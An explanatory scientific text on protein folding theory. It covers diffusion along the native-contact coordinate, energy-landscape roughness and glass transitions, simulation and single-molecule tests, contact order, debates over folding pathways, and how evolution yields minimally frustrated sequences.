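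Transition state theory, the usual theory of chemical reaction rates, assumes that every molecule that crosses the barrier completes the reaction. Folding chains do not behave this way along Q. In simulations by Socci and colleagues, chains crossed and recrossed the barrier region many times before folding. Using transition state theory would require a very complicated coordinate that accounted for individual traps. The diffusion formula depends much less on the choice of coordinate, provided each elementary move of the chain changes the coordinate only slightly.

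### How roughness slows the chain

In the random energy model, a chain at temperature T typically occupies conformations that lie ΔE²/T below the mean energy of their layer. Most neighbouring conformations have energies near the mean, so the chain has to climb by ΔE²/T to leave. The chance that thermal motion supplies this much energy is about exp(−ΔE²/T²), which gives

D = D₀·exp(−ΔE²/T²).

D₀ is the diffusion coefficient on a smooth landscape. A roughness equal to T slows the chain by a factor of 2.7, 2T by a factor of 55, and 3T by about 8,000. Onuchic and colleagues compare the traps to speed bumps, which slow both the drift toward the native state and the random motion around it.

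This formula holds above about 2Tg. At lower temperatures, climbing to the mean energy takes so long that the chain more often leaves through a rare exit with an unusually low barrier. Bryngelson and Wolynes's theory then gives

D = D₀·exp[−S₀ + ΔE²·(1/Tg − 1/T)²].

At Tg the last term is zero, and D has fallen by the factor exp(S₀) that brings back Levinthal's problem.

Folding is therefore fastest at an intermediate temperature. At high temperatures the free-energy barrier is high, because the entropy of the unfolded chain counts for more. At low temperatures the barrier is smaller, but the diffusion coefficient D falls steeply. A plot of the logarithm of the folding time against 1/T is a curve with a minimum, whereas a simple chemical reaction gives a straight line. Experiments on real proteins often give curved plots too, but these are weak evidence for roughness, because the attraction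 between oily residues changes with temperature and would curve the plot even without roughness.

### How averaging fails near the glass temperature

Near Tg the chain occupies only the few lowest conformations at each Q. Their energies depend on the exact sequence, so the average for the layer no longer describes them. The chain also stops moving among them quickly. Plotkin and Wolynes (1998), in *Non-Markovian Configurational Diffusion and Reaction Coordinates for Protein Folding*, find that at or below Tg the probability of an escape time t falls off as

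t^−(1 + T/Tg).

Below Tg the exponent's magnitude is less than 2, so the distribution falls off too slowly to have a finite mean. A real chain has a longest escape time, so its mean escape time is finite, but a few of the deepest traps account for most of it. A single D therefore can't represent the typical rate of movement.

With so few conformations, individual molecules also fold at different rates, depending on the trap each has fallen into, so the unfolded population no longer decays as a single exponential. Only a few routes lead out of the traps, and a mutation that blocks a route or removes a trap can change the folding time considerably.

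The averaging may fail for only part of the folding process. Because the number of available conformations shrinks as Q rises, each layer has its own glass temperature, and a chain at a fixed temperature may run out of entropy and reach its glass transition partway to the native state. Onuchic and colleagues estimated that, for a helical protein of 60 residues at its folding temperature, the barrier is at Q = 0.60 and the glass transition is at Q = 0.71. The chain therefore passes its main bottleneck before the averaging fails, so Q can still predict the folding rate. If the glass transition came first, the rate would depend on particular traps.

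### A test on a 27-bead chain

Socci and colleagues tested whether diffusion along Q gives the right folding times for their chain with three types of bead, whose native state has 28 contacts. At Tf the free-energy curve has a native valley at Q = 28 and an unfolded one near Q = 7. In the unfolded valley the chain is already compact, with about 20 contacts, but only seven or eight of them are native. The chain collapses so much faster than it folds that the researchers needed no separate coordinate for compactness.

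The free-energy curve has a barrier near Q = 15, but they placed the transition region between Q = 16 and Q = 22 after watching which chains turned back. A higher peak at Q = 25 hardly affects folding, because some single moves take the chain from Q = 23 to the native state. A free-energy curve alone does not show such shortcuts.

To measure D, they followed Q in chains that had not crossed the barrier (Q below 17). Q fluctuates around its average there, and its correlation with its own earlier values fades with time. They fitted the slow part of this decay to obtain a correlation time τ_corr, and then calculated

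D = ⟨ΔQ²⟩/τ_corr,

where ⟨ΔQ²⟩ is the average squared fluctuation of Q. They used the same D at every Q and replaced the double integral with a sum over whole numbers of contacts. The sum stopped at Q = 23, since the rest of the journey takes little time.

They also tried a shorter formula. If the valley and the barrier have the same curvature, the Kramers expression reduces to

τ ≈ 2π·τ_corr·exp(ΔF‡/T).

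For comparison, they ran many folding simulations from random unfolded conformations at each temperature and averaged the times. Both formulas predicted the fastest folding time to well within a factor of two and reproduced the slowdown at higher and lower temperatures. At Tf, folding took about three million steps on average, but the final passage over the barrier and down to the native state took only about 100,000. The chain spent nearly all the remaining time wandering in the unfolded valley.

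This is good evidence that Q is enough to calculate this chain's folding rate. But F(Q) and D came from simulations of the same chain, so the calculation does not predict folding from the sequence alone. The chain's sequence was also designed to fold well.

The formula for D was less well supported than the diffusion equation. Between Tg and 2Tg, Bryngelson and Wolynes's expression fits the measured D with ΔE² of about 15, but direct measurements of ΔE² gave 22 to 51. Socci and colleagues attribute the difference to correlations that the random energy model leaves out. However, the simpler exp(−ΔE²/T²) also fits adequately, with ΔE² of about 8, and a fixed energy barrier of about 7Tf fits as well as Bryngelson and Wolynes's expression. The data therefore confirm that D falls steeply on cooling, but they don't establish which law it follows.

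The same simulations show that averaging can break down. For each Q, the researchers calculated the probability that two independent snapshots of the chain would have exactly the same conformation. At Tg this probability was appreciable even when few native contacts had formed, so a few conformations already dominated. At Tf it was appreciable mostly near the native state.

Plotkin and Wolynes examined the assumption that each step of Q depends only on its current value. Slow rearrangements elsewhere in the chain make Q's next step depend on its past values too, and this memory matters when a rearrangement lasts about as long as a barrier crossing. For the 27-bead chain, including memory raised the folding rate to 1.57 times the simple Kramers value. A further correction for the shape of the barrier lowered the rate to 1.33 times that value.

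The simple formula is therefore accurate enough for the rate, but Q locates the transition state poorly. About 70 per cent of the crossings in the calculation were spread over a range of Q equal to 44 per cent of the distance between the two valleys. The range was only 4 per cent along a coordinate that combined Q with the slower motions.

### The same structure with and without frustration

The lattice test used one chain that folds well. Nymeyer and colleagues compared two model chains with the same native structure, a four-stranded barrel, but very different amounts of frustration. Each chain has 46 beads that move freely in space. In the frustrated version, which J. D. Honeycutt and Devarajan Thirumalai had introduced, the beads are oily, water-attracting or neutral. Every oily bead attracts every other, so oily beads can form many favourable contacts that are absent from the barrel.

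For the other version, Nymeyer and colleagues identified 47 pairs of beads that touch in the barrel and let only those pairs attract. They called this chain Gō-like, after Gō's models. The table gives temperatures and times in simulation units.

| | Frustrated chain | Gō-like chain |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive pairs | All pairs of oily beads | 47 native pairs |
| Collapse temperature | 0.72 | 0.42 |
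| Folding temperature, Tf | Below 0.4 | 0.42 |
| Glass temperature, Tg | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Tf/Tg | About 0.9 | About 8 |
| Shortest average folding time | 900, at T = 0.6 | 100, at T = 0.2 |
| Decay of the unfolded population | Power law at T = 0.45 | Single exponential down to about T = 0.1 |

The Gō-like chain collapses and folds at the same temperature. Its energy and entropy both change smoothly with Q and nearly cancel, leaving a barrier of about 3Tf. Nymeyer and colleagues did not compare its folding times with a diffusion calculation, but one would expect the smooth curves and the single exponential if Q described its folding well.

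The frustrated chain loses most of its entropy when it collapses. Little energy is then left to favour the barrel over other compact structures. Below a temperature of 0.5, the chain runs out of entropy at a Q of about 0.3. At a temperature of 0.45, some runs folded in 500 time units and others had not folded after 50,000.

In one likely trap, the first strand, made entirely of oily beads, bends back and sticks to itself. In other low-energy structures, one or more of the barrel's strands have slid along and turned by 180 degrees. Individual runs stayed in traps for long periods, but the traps did not appear in the free-energy curve along Q. To tell the trapped structures apart, the researchers needed other coordinates, which they derived from the largest collective movements of the beads.

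Both chains have the same native structure, so Q works for one and fails for the other because their interactions differ. *Energy Landscape of a Model Protein* describes a similar contrast. Its graph of the landscape has the features of a funnel once a Gō-type model removes the frustration.

The frustrated chain was also less robust. Weakening its backbone's preference for straight stretches by 25 per cent made the barrel unstable at every temperature. Removing that preference entirely from the Gō-like chain reduced its stability by only 36 per cent.

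The two chains are extreme cases, however. The Gō-like chain's Tf/Tg of 8 is far above the estimate of about 1.6 for a small protein, because the model leaves out non-native attraction by design. The value of 0.9 for the frustrated chain is uncertain, since its Tf lies at temperatures where the simulations did not sample conformations reliably.

### Funnel, coordinate and route

A funnel requires only that the average energy fall toward the native state by more than the roughness. Whether one coordinate is enough to describe folding is a separate question, and so is whether folding follows a single route. The chain's compactness and helix content may need their own coordinates, though Socci and colleagues expect Q to be enough when those two quantities stay constant or closely follow Q. Large proteins may need separate coordinates for parts that fold independently, each with its own funnel.

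Q can also fail if folding depends on a small nucleus, a group of residues that must come together before the rest can fold quickly. If the nucleus has only a few contacts, two chains with the same Q may be on opposite sides of the barrier because only one has formed it. Onuchic and colleagues cite very different estimates of the nucleus's size. Bryngelson and Wolynes calculated that it was comparable to the whole protein, Alexei Finkelstein estimated about a third of a single folding unit, and simulations by Shakhnovich's group suggested three or four key residues. Q is a much better coordinate if the larger estimates are right.

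A protein can have one good folding coordinate without having a funnel. Krivov, in *Protein Folding Free Energy Landscape along the Committor*, treats the committor as the optimal coordinate. The committor is the probability that a chain released from a given conformation will fold before it unfolds, and a frustrated chain has one too. But estimating it directly for even one conformation takes many simulations, so it is not a short description. A funnel makes it plausible that a simple count of contacts will do nearly as well. Zheng and Best, in *Reduction of All-Atom Protein Folding Dynamics to One-Dimensional Diffusion*, found that it did for ten small proteins in atomistic simulations.

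A funnel can contain many folding routes. The averaging argument assumes that the chain can reach the barrier in many ways, and *From Levinthal to pathways to funnels* (Dill and Chan, 1997) describes folding as an ensemble of chains flowing in parallel. Some routes may be more common than others. At Q = 0.6, near the barrier of the 27-bead chain, some native contacts are almost always present and others are almost always absent, because the chain's connectivity makes some contacts easier to form than others.

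A chain that folds quickly can still follow a recognisable pathway. Pande and Rokhsar (1998) analysed hundreds of folding events in a fast-folding lattice chain in *Folding pathway of a lattice model for protein folding*. The details differed from run to run, but statistically the chain followed a pathway with partly folded intermediates, and its transition-state conformations shared core structures. A frustrated chain below Tg also follows only a few routes, but in that case traps determine which routes remain open.

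## How well one coordinate describes real proteins

The chains in these simulations had a few dozen beads and simplified forces. A real protein has far more atoms, moves in water, and can form the non-native contacts that a Gō-like model leaves out, so Q may not work for it. A direct test requires following every atom of a protein while it folds, which experiments cannot do. David Shaw and his co-workers built a special-purpose computer, Anton, that can simulate folding in this detail for small proteins.

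### Transition states in atomistic simulations

Best, Hummer and Eaton (2013), in *Native contacts determine protein folding mechanisms in atomistic simulations*, analysed long simulations that Shaw's group had published. The simulations represent every atom of the protein and the surrounding water. The protein folds and unfolds repeatedly at a constant temperature, with no added force pushing it toward the native state. Best and colleagues kept the nine proteins that had at least 20 residues and a free-energy barrier along Q, including ubiquitin, a redesigned version of protein G, and part of the protein villin. The largest had about 80 residues, and the folding times ranged from microseconds to milliseconds.

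Their test uses transition paths, the short stretches of a run in which the protein crosses directly from the unfolded valley to the folded one or back. Suppose that a conformation has probability p of folding before it unfolds. At equilibrium the motion has the same statistics forwards and backwards in time, so p is also the probability that the chain was last in the folded state. The chain is on a transition path if it came from one state and will reach the other, which has probability

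P(TP) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The probability that a protein is on a transition path is largest, at 1/2, when p = 1/2, the condition that defines the transition state. If all the conformations at some value of Q are transition states, a protein found at that Q is on a transition path half of the time. If only some are, the fraction is lower.

The share follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(TP|Q) = P(Q|TP)·P(TP) / P(Q).

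In an invented example, a protein spends 1 per cent of its time on transition paths, and a fifth of that time near Q = 0.6. If it spends 0.4 per cent of its total time near Q = 0.6, the probability that it is on a transition path when it is there is 0.2 × 0.01/0.004 = 0.5, the maximum. If unfolded chains often reached Q = 0.6 and turned back, raising the total time there to 2 per cent, the probability would be only 0.1.

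The peak was about 0.46 for a Gō model of protein G, where Q should work well, and about 0.45, at Q ≈ 0.67, for the atomistic protein G variant. The other eight proteins also had a sharp peak near 1/2. In a few cases the estimate exceeded 1/2 because the runs contained few transition paths, which made the statistical error large. The total number of non-native contacts, by contrast, was a poor coordinate.

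Q did better here than on lattices, where earlier studies had often found it a poor guide to the transition state. Best and colleagues speculate that this is because lattice chains have so few permitted moves that a chain with many native contacts may still be many steps from folding.

Zheng and Best later checked the motion along Q as well as the position of the transition state. For their ten small proteins, diffusion along Q reproduced the folding rates, the durations of the transition paths, and how chains that start at the same Q spread out over time.

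### Native and non-native contacts

Non-native contacts could matter even if Q gives a good result, because some of them might regularly help native contacts to form. Best and colleagues therefore examined every pair of residues separately, in two ways.

They first compared how long each contact lasted on transition paths and in the unfolded state. A contact began when two non-hydrogen atoms came within 3.5 ångströms and ended when the nearest pair was more than 8 ångströms apart. With a single limit, small vibrations would have split one lasting contact into many brief ones. Native contacts tended to last longer on transition paths. Non-native contacts were about as likely to last longer as shorter, and most of the variation among them matched that in a control made of random segments of the unfolded trajectory.

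A few non-native contacts did last unusually long on transition paths, but nearly all of them were next to native contacts. For example, if residues 10 and 40 touch in the native state, residues 11 and 42 will often be close together when that contact forms. When the researchers removed every non-native contact within a total of four positions of a native one, almost no long-lived non-native contacts remained. The same neighbouring contacts also lasted longer in the Gō model, where non-native pairs only repel each other, so geometry is enough to explain them.

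The second test measured how likely a protein outside the folded state is to be on a transition path when a particular contact is present. Again, the informative contacts were native or next to native ones. Some native contacts were uninformative because they were already common in the unfolded state. For example, one hairpin of the protein G variant is largely formed in the unfolded state, so its presence does little to predict whether the chain is about to fold. The absence of particular non-native contacts did not predict folding either.

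These tests concern which contacts determine the course of folding. As Best and colleagues acknowledge, they do not measure how much non-native contacts slow the chain or raise the barrier. They are also weaker evidence for minimal frustration than they may appear. In *The limited role of non-native contacts in folding pathways*, Gin, Garrahan and Geissler (2008) studied hundreds of thousands of sequences of a 48-bead lattice chain, all with the same native structure. For each sequence, they recorded the order in which native contacts formed permanently, first with all interactions and then with the non-native ones switched off. The two orders had a similarity of about 0.9, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with at most about 0.2 between different sequences.

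The agreement was as good for the slowest sequences that Gin and colleagues could follow as for the fastest. Non-native contacts can therefore slow folding a great deal without changing the order of events once the chain starts to make progress. Even if only native contacts shape a protein's folding mechanism, the protein may not be minimally frustrated, so the evidence for low frustration has to come from elsewhere.

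### The slow helices of α3D

The exception among the nine proteins was α3D, a bundle of three helices that protein designers made from scratch. Its non-native contacts predicted transition paths even when they were far from any native contact. In the simulated transition paths, the helices often packed together with one shifted slightly along its neighbour. Best and colleagues suggest that each helix's repeating sequence allows this, because a shifted helix still has suitable partners to pack against. They saw a similar pattern in λ-repressor, a natural protein that is also made of helices. α3D's designers had aimed for a stable structure, whereas evolution may also have selected against such misalignments.

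Experiments confirmed that α3D moves slowly and identified a cause. Chung, Piana-Agostinetti and colleagues combined single-molecule fluorescence measurements with atomistic simulations in *Structural origin of slow diffusion in protein folding* (2015). They measured how long the transition paths last. Unlike the folding time, this duration depends mostly on how fast the chain moves, so measuring both times helps distinguish whether folding is slow because of a high barrier or slow diffusion.

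When Chung and colleagues lowered the pH from 7.5 to 3.2, α3D folded 15 times as fast, with no change in the barrier height. They traced the slowness at neutral pH to non-native salt bridges, attractions between positively and negatively charged residues on different helices. In acid, the negatively charged residues pick up protons and lose their charge, so these bridges cannot form.

According to the formula D = D₀·exp(−ΔE²/T²), a fifteenfold reduction in D requires ΔE² to rise by 2.7 (kT)². If the landscape were smooth in acid, the roughness at neutral pH would be about 1.6 kT, which is modest. This estimate is only approximate because real salt bridges are specific interactions rather than random energies.

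Despite these non-native contacts, Q located α3D's transition states in the 2013 test. The added frustration lowered the diffusion coefficient, but Q remained a usable coordinate, as the theory predicts for a chain well above its glass temperature. α3D may not be unusual among designed proteins. *Slow Transition Path Times Reveal a Complex Folding Barrier* reports exceptionally slow crossings in another designed protein, ROSS, and attributes them to high-energy intermediates.

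### Friction and memory

α3D shows that the speed of movement along Q can matter as much as the free-energy curve. Whether one diffusion coefficient can represent this speed is still in dispute. One complication is friction that depends on earlier values of Q, the memory effect that Plotkin and Wolynes calculated for the 27-bead chain.

*Fast protein folding is governed by memory-dependent friction* (2022) breaks the friction into parts, each of which fades over a different time. Its correction factor is the ratio between the barrier-crossing time with these parts included and the time with all memory and inertia set to zero. The paper concludes that memory has a decisive effect. Tepper and colleagues add that the friction also varies with Q, and *Position-dependent friction in protein folding from a GLE* (2026) develops a method for extracting this variation and applies it to villin.

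An earlier analysis, *A Toolbox for Quantifying Memory in Dynamics Along Reaction Coordinates* (2021), found much less memory in simulations of a WW domain, a small protein made mainly of strands. Memory along Q lasted less than 100 nanoseconds and was strongest within the folded valley. Folding and unfolding took more than a microsecond, so those transitions were effectively memoryless. Whether memory matters may therefore depend on the protein and on how closely a model must match its motion at short times.

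These studies all use Q, but their descriptions differ in how much else they require. With a constant D, the description is a free-energy curve and one number. If D varies with Q, it requires two curves, and if the friction also has memory, it requires a function of time at each value of Q. *Accurate protein-folding transition-path statistics from a simple free-energy landscape* (2018) points out that researchers usually need the transition paths they hope to predict in order to find how D varies along the coordinate, or to find a coordinate along which D is constant.

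### Pulling on single molecules

The accuracy of a simulation depends on its energy function. For the WW domain in the memory analysis, the simulated unfolding time was 21 microseconds, while the experimental estimate was 5.7 microseconds. In 2016, experimenters avoided this problem by testing the one-dimensional diffusion model on real molecules.

The experimenters attached DNA handles to both ends of a hamster prion protein and held it between two beads in laser traps. Under a steady pull of 9 to 10 piconewtons, the protein was about equally likely to be folded or unfolded and kept switching between the two states. They recorded its extension x, the distance between its ends, through 3,759 transitions. In separate measurements, they stretched the molecule repeatedly to obtain the free-energy profile G(x).

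If the protein diffuses over this profile with a constant D, then the probability that it reaches the folded state at x_f before the unfolded state at x_u is

p(x) = ∫ exp[G(y)/kT] dy (from x to x_u) / ∫ exp[G(y)/kT] dy (from x_f to x_u).

D cancels, so the profile alone predicts p(x), and 2p(1 − p) gives the expected share of time on transition paths. The experimenters also observed this share directly. It reached a maximum of about 0.45 very close to the top of the measured barrier, and the prediction matched the peak's position, height and width within experimental uncertainty. The structured part of the protein has 104 residues, with three helices and two strands, so the agreement is not limited to the simplest folds.

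The same test partly failed for a leucine zipper, in which two helices wind around each other. This molecule passes through an intermediate. Diffusion described the step between its most folded form and the intermediate reasonably well, but not the step between the intermediate and the unfolded state. In the latter step, the molecule entered the barrier region and turned back more often than predicted, so extension is evidently a poor coordinate there.

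The experiment supports one-dimensional diffusion more directly than it supports the use of Q. The instrument measures extension, and the number of native contacts at a given extension is unknown. Pulling on the protein may also favour routes that would be less common without the force. The prion protein also misfolds briefly at times, and the analysis corrected for these episodes to isolate native folding.

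### Contact order and folding rates

Q tracks the folding progress of one protein, but it doesn't directly explain why some proteins fold much faster than others. *Topology, Stability, Sequence, and Length* (Plaxco, Simons and colleagues, 2000) reports that among simple proteins with a single folding unit, the fastest fold a million times as fast as the slowest. If the prefactors were equal, their barrier heights would differ by about 14 kT.

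A simple property of the native structure accounts for much of the variation. Plaxco, Simons and Baker (1998), in *Contact Order, Transition State Placement and the Refolding Rates*, defined the relative contact order as

CO = (1/LN)·Σ ΔS,

where L is the number of residues, N is the number of native contacts, and ΔS is the number of positions separating the two residues of a contact along the chain. The twelve-residue hairpin used earlier to illustrate Q has contacts with separations of 11, 9, 7, 5 and 3. They add up to 35, so CO = 35/(12 × 5) = 0.58. A helix of the same length whose contacts all link residues three positions apart would have a CO of 3/12 = 0.25.

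Plaxco and colleagues correlated several properties with the logarithm of the folding rate for twelve unrelated proteins that fold in a single step. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation and the probability of one this strong arising by chance.

| Property | Correlation with log folding rate | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Relative contact order | 0.81 | 0.001 |
| Helical content | 0.48 | 0.12 |
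| Chain length | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Stability | 0.13 | 0.68 |

Proteins with mostly local contacts folded faster. Contact order accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the logarithm of the folding rate (the square of the correlation, 0.81). Some theorists had expected the opposite, because strong local interactions could roughen the landscape or stabilise the unfolded chain. The researchers called their results preliminary because they had studied only twelve proteins.

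The correlation supports one part of the funnel picture, because if accidental traps determined folding rates, the arrangement of native contacts would predict them poorly. A likely explanation for the correlation is that the chain loses more entropy when distant parts come together, which raises the barrier. Faísca, Travasso and colleagues (2012), in *Why Do Protein Folding Rates Correlate with Metrics of Native Topology?*, tested the relationship in a model where only native interactions attract. They rearranged the order of segments along the chain, which changes contact order but leaves other properties, such as stability, the same. They found that in structures with high contact order, the transition state has a contact order close to that of the native state.

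The lack of a correlation with stability fits the theory less well, because the theory makes the stability gap central to fast folding. But all twelve proteins fold well, so their gaps may all be large enough that further differences hardly affect the rate. Plaxco and colleagues note that greater stability often does go with faster folding among closely related proteins with the same fold, and for a single protein in different solutions.

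Later data narrowed the range of proteins to which the rule applies. *Folding of a LysM Domain* describes a domain with 48 structured residues that folds much faster than its relative contact order suggests. It also cites a larger survey in which relative contact order failed to predict the rates of short peptides and of large proteins that fold in several steps. One revision, absolute contact order, leaves out the division by chain length, so larger proteins of similar shape have higher values. This improved the predictions across all the proteins considered. Contact order remains a standard baseline, and *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* uses it as one for 79 proteins that fold in one step. Most of the structure-prediction programs it compares generated folding pathways with no correlation to the measured rates.

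### One route or many

S. Walter Englander and Leland Mayne dispute the view, found in the averaging argument, that a chain can reach its native state in many ways. In *The nature of protein folding pathways* (2014), they hold that proteins consist of cooperative units of about 20 residues, called foldons. Each foldon folds as a whole, and the foldons assemble in a definite order because those already in place help the next one to form.

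Their evidence comes mainly from hydrogen exchange. Certain hydrogen atoms on a protein's backbone exchange with hydrogen from water unless a hydrogen bond protects them. The experimenter replaces these atoms with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, while the protein is unfolded, then lets folding begin in ordinary water. At a chosen moment, a pulse of high pH lasting a few milliseconds replaces deuterium with hydrogen at every unprotected position. The experimenter then cuts the protein into fragments and weighs them. A heavy fragment comes from a part of the chain that had already folded when the pulse arrived, and the proportion of heavy fragments from that part gives the share of molecules in which it had folded.

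Ribonuclease H, an enzyme of 155 residues, folded in four steps in this experiment. One helix and one strand formed first, followed by a neighbouring helix and strand, then two more helices, and finally the ends of the chain. Maltose-binding protein, which has 370 residues, collapsed at once into a disordered globule. Its molecules then all formed the same intermediate, with a time constant of 7 seconds, even though a disordered globule might be expected to fold by many routes. They finished folding over the next minute or two. Englander and Mayne conclude that less than 5 per cent of the molecules took any other route.

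Englander and Mayne also reinterpret some of the earlier evidence for parallel routes. Older exchange experiments on cytochrome c had suggested that different molecules fold their parts in different orders. Englander and Mayne attribute this result to clumping in concentrated samples and to a 50-millisecond pulse, during which folded parts could briefly open and pick up hydrogen. With a more dilute sample and a 10-millisecond pulse, all the molecules joined the helices at the two ends of the chain first. In another protein, α-Trp synthase, four apparent tracks came from the amino acid proline, which has two shapes and can get stuck in the wrong one. Researchers removed the extra tracks one at a time by replacing prolines or adding an enzyme that switches them between shapes. On this view, some molecules fold slowly because of an error along the common route.

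Englander and Mayne argue that the small size of foldons also solves Levinthal's problem. Whether it does depends on how many conformations each residue can take. With two per residue, a foldon of 20 residues has about a million conformations, and trying them all at one picosecond each would take a microsecond. With the ten that Wolynes and colleagues allow, there are 10²⁰ conformations, and the search would take about three years. Unless the smaller count is right, the chain needs some bias toward native structure even within a foldon.

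Wolynes and William Eaton, a co-author of the 2013 atomistic test, took the opposite position in a 2017 letter, *Theory, simulations, and experiments show that proteins fold by multiple pathways*. It followed a commentary from the same year, *Clash between energy landscape theory and foldon-dependent protein folding*.

Several experiments support the view that a protein can fold or unfold by more than one pathway. Guinn, Jagannathan and Marqusee (2015), in *Single-molecule chemo-mechanical unfolding reveals multiple transition state barriers*, combined chemical denaturant, mechanical force and mutations to study how a small protein unfolds. They found several pathways with structurally different transition states, and small changes in the sequence or surroundings shifted the balance among them. Occasional misfolding alone would not explain this, because it would slow some molecules without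 creating a second productive transition state.

Lapidus, in *The Road Less Traveled in Protein Folding*, reviews other proteins that seem to fold by more than one route. Researchers who pulled on single molecules of the enzyme SOD1 identified seven intermediates. The intermediates visited varied between molecules and between pulls on the same molecule. A WW domain responded differently to a sudden change in pressure than to one in temperature. Researchers interpreted this as two routes, with a different one of its two hairpins forming first in each. Lapidus argues that multiple routes are hard to detect because most instruments follow only one part of the protein, and because the routes in a funnel should take similar times. But she notes that researchers mostly inferred multiple routes when no simpler explanation was available.

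The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Englander and Mayne accept that the chain forms each foldon through a disordered search along many tracks. A funnel can also have a preferred route. In Shaw's simulations of twelve small proteins, folding mostly followed one dominant route. Gin and colleagues found that unequal strengths among native contacts lead to a particular order of folding, even with non-native interactions switched off. When all native contacts were equally strong, the order varied much more from run to run.

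The chain's connectivity also matters. *Take home lessons from studies of related proteins* describes experiments that joined the original ends of the protein S6 and cut the chain elsewhere. Structure is spread throughout the normal protein's transition state but concentrated in one part of the rearranged protein's. Some proteins fit neither account well. *A conserved folding nucleus sculpts the free energy landscape* reports this for a family of barrel-shaped enzymes, whose eight similar units do not act as comparable starting points for folding.

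Q could be a good coordinate under either view. If foldons form in a fixed order, each adds native contacts, so Q rises from one intermediate to the next, though F(Q) may then have several valleys. If there are parallel routes, a single F(Q) curve can still give the right rate as long as chains switch easily between routes and move along them at similar speeds. Q is a poor coordinate when conformations with the same number of native contacts differ greatly in their chance of folding, which can happen in both cases.

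The averaging argument can still hold if a protein folds along a defined pathway. Hydrogen exchange shows which parts of the chain have folded but not the exact conformation of the rest. After the first foldon of maltose-binding protein has formed, most of the protein's 370 residues can still take an enormous number of arrangements, and the energy differences among them may largely cancel. However, the experiments do challenge the idea that folding can start almost anywhere in the chain with roughly equal ease.

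### Proteins outside the tests

The tests of Q and the hydrogen-exchange experiments involve largely different proteins. Atomistic simulations have to cover many folding events, so they are mostly limited to small proteins that fold within about a millisecond. Maltose-binding protein takes roughly 100,000 times as long. The 2013 test also required a visible barrier along Q, so it would have excluded any protein whose barrier did not show up along Q. The contact-order data come from single-domain proteins chosen for their simple folding.

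Best and colleagues considered whether fast folders might be unusually free of frustration. One concern was that their chains might stay open until they fold, with little chance to form non-native contacts. But the simulated unfolded chains were compact, mostly with radii no more than about 10 per cent larger than the folded protein's, so non-native contacts had ample opportunity to form. This answers that concern if real unfolded chains are equally compact, but it does not show that the result holds for large proteins.

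The six proteins Tepper and colleagues studied are again small fast folders, and their trajectories also come from Anton. *Accurate protein-folding transition-path statistics from a simple free-energy landscape* leaves open whether a single good coordinate always exists for large proteins, which may fold by more complicated or parallel routes.

Knotted proteins are a more specific problem because one end of the chain must pass through a loop, and a conformation can have many native contacts while that end is still on the wrong side. *The Role of Non-Native Interactions in the Folding of Knotted Proteins* describes simulations of the knotted protein MJ0366 in which temporary non-native salt bridges help move the end through. The same review reports that non-native interactions have a negligible effect on an unknotted WW domain, the kind of small protein for which Q has worked best.

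## How evolution produces sequences with little frustration

Most of the proteins in these tests evolved, and according to energy landscape theory, evolution is why they have little frustration. Evolution can change a chain's shape only indirectly, by changing its sequence, and each new sequence has its own energy landscape.

### Two landscapes

An energy landscape covers all the conformations of one sequence, and thermal motion carries the chain across it in a fraction of a second. A fitness landscape covers all possible sequences, and the height at each one is the reproductive success of organisms that carry it. A population moves across this landscape by mutation and selection over many generations. A chain of 60 residues has 20⁶⁰, or about 10⁷⁸, possible sequences, which is more than the estimated 10⁶⁰ conformations of a single sequence.

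Both searches seem hopeless if done at random, and *How far can you go?*, a 2026 review of laboratory evolution, treats them as the same kind of navigation problem. However, a single step on the fitness landscape replaces the entire energy landscape. For example, changing one bead turned lattice sequence 005 into 004 and also raised its folding temperature. A funneled energy landscape also doesn't make the fitness landscape smooth, since there could be many separate fitness peaks, each occupied by a protein that folds well.

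To connect the two, one needs a rule that gives a sequence's fitness from its energy landscape. *Evolution shapes interaction patterns for epistasis and specific protein binding* (2024) uses two quantities. One is the stability of the native state. In the random energy model, at a temperature T above Tg, this is

ΔG = δE − T·S₀ − ΔE²/2T,

where δE is again the depth of the native state below the mean energy. The other quantity represents how easily the chain reaches the native state:

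Λ = δE / [ΔE·√(2S₀)].

This ratio, the native state's depth relative to a random chain's lowest energy, determines Tf/Tg. A mutation that increases δE raises both ΔG and Λ, so it is hard to tell from natural sequences alone whether evolution selected for stability or for ease of folding. Sequences that have not undergone natural selection provide better evidence.

### Random sequences

In *Implications of thermodynamics of protein folding for evolution of primary sequences*, Shakhnovich and Gutin (1990) used spin-glass methods to study how often a random chain has one fold that dominates all the others. They found that, below a critical temperature, this probability rises rapidly as the temperature falls, and concluded that a significant proportion of all sequences could have a dominant fold.

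The random energy model shows how this works. Below Tg, the probability that a random chain spends more than a share y of its time in a single conformation (for y of at least one half) is

P = [sin(πT/Tg) / (πT/Tg)] · [(1 − y)/y]^(T/Tg).

At 0.8 times the glass temperature Tg, about 23 per cent of random chains spend more than half their time in one conformation, but only 0.6 per cent spend more than 99 per cent of their time in one. At 0.5Tg, the figures are 64 and 6 per cent. A dominant fold therefore does not prove that evolution selected the sequence. But all these chains are below Tg, so they would take far too long to reach that fold.

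A useful protein needs a fold that dominates well above Tg, and the same model gives the share of random sequences that have one. The expected number of conformations at least δE below the mean is about exp(S₀ − δE²/2ΔE²). Inserting the depth required for a given Tf/Tg yields

fraction ≈ exp[−(S₀/4)·(Tf/Tg − Tg/Tf)²].

A chain of 60 residues with 4 × 10¹⁰ compact conformations has an entropy S₀ of about 24, and roughly one random sequence in 330 would reach a ratio of 1.6. If the entropy were 50, one in 140,000 would. Such sequences would be uncommon, but at a rate of one in 330 there would still be more than 10⁷⁵ of them with 60 residues.

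This estimate is probably much too high. It assumes that every random chain collapses into a compact globule and stays dissolved, and it ignores similarities in energy between related conformations. Scalley-Kim and Baker (2004), in *Characterization of the Folding Energy Landscapes of Computer Generated Proteins*, describe the fraction of random sequences with a stable, well-defined structure as infinitesimally small.

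Experiments on random libraries have given more favourable results, though by a looser standard. LaBean, Butt and colleagues (2011), in *Protein Folding Absent Selection*, made libraries of random chains 71 residues long, with amino acids in roughly the proportions found in natural globular proteins. They produced each chain attached to ubiquitin, a small natural protein, and then cut it free. They used circular dichroism, which measures how a sample absorbs polarised light, to find how much helix and strand the chains contained, and fluorescence to find whether certain residues were buried. Compact shapes, helices and cooperative unfolding were common, and the researchers concluded that small proteins can have these properties without natural selection.

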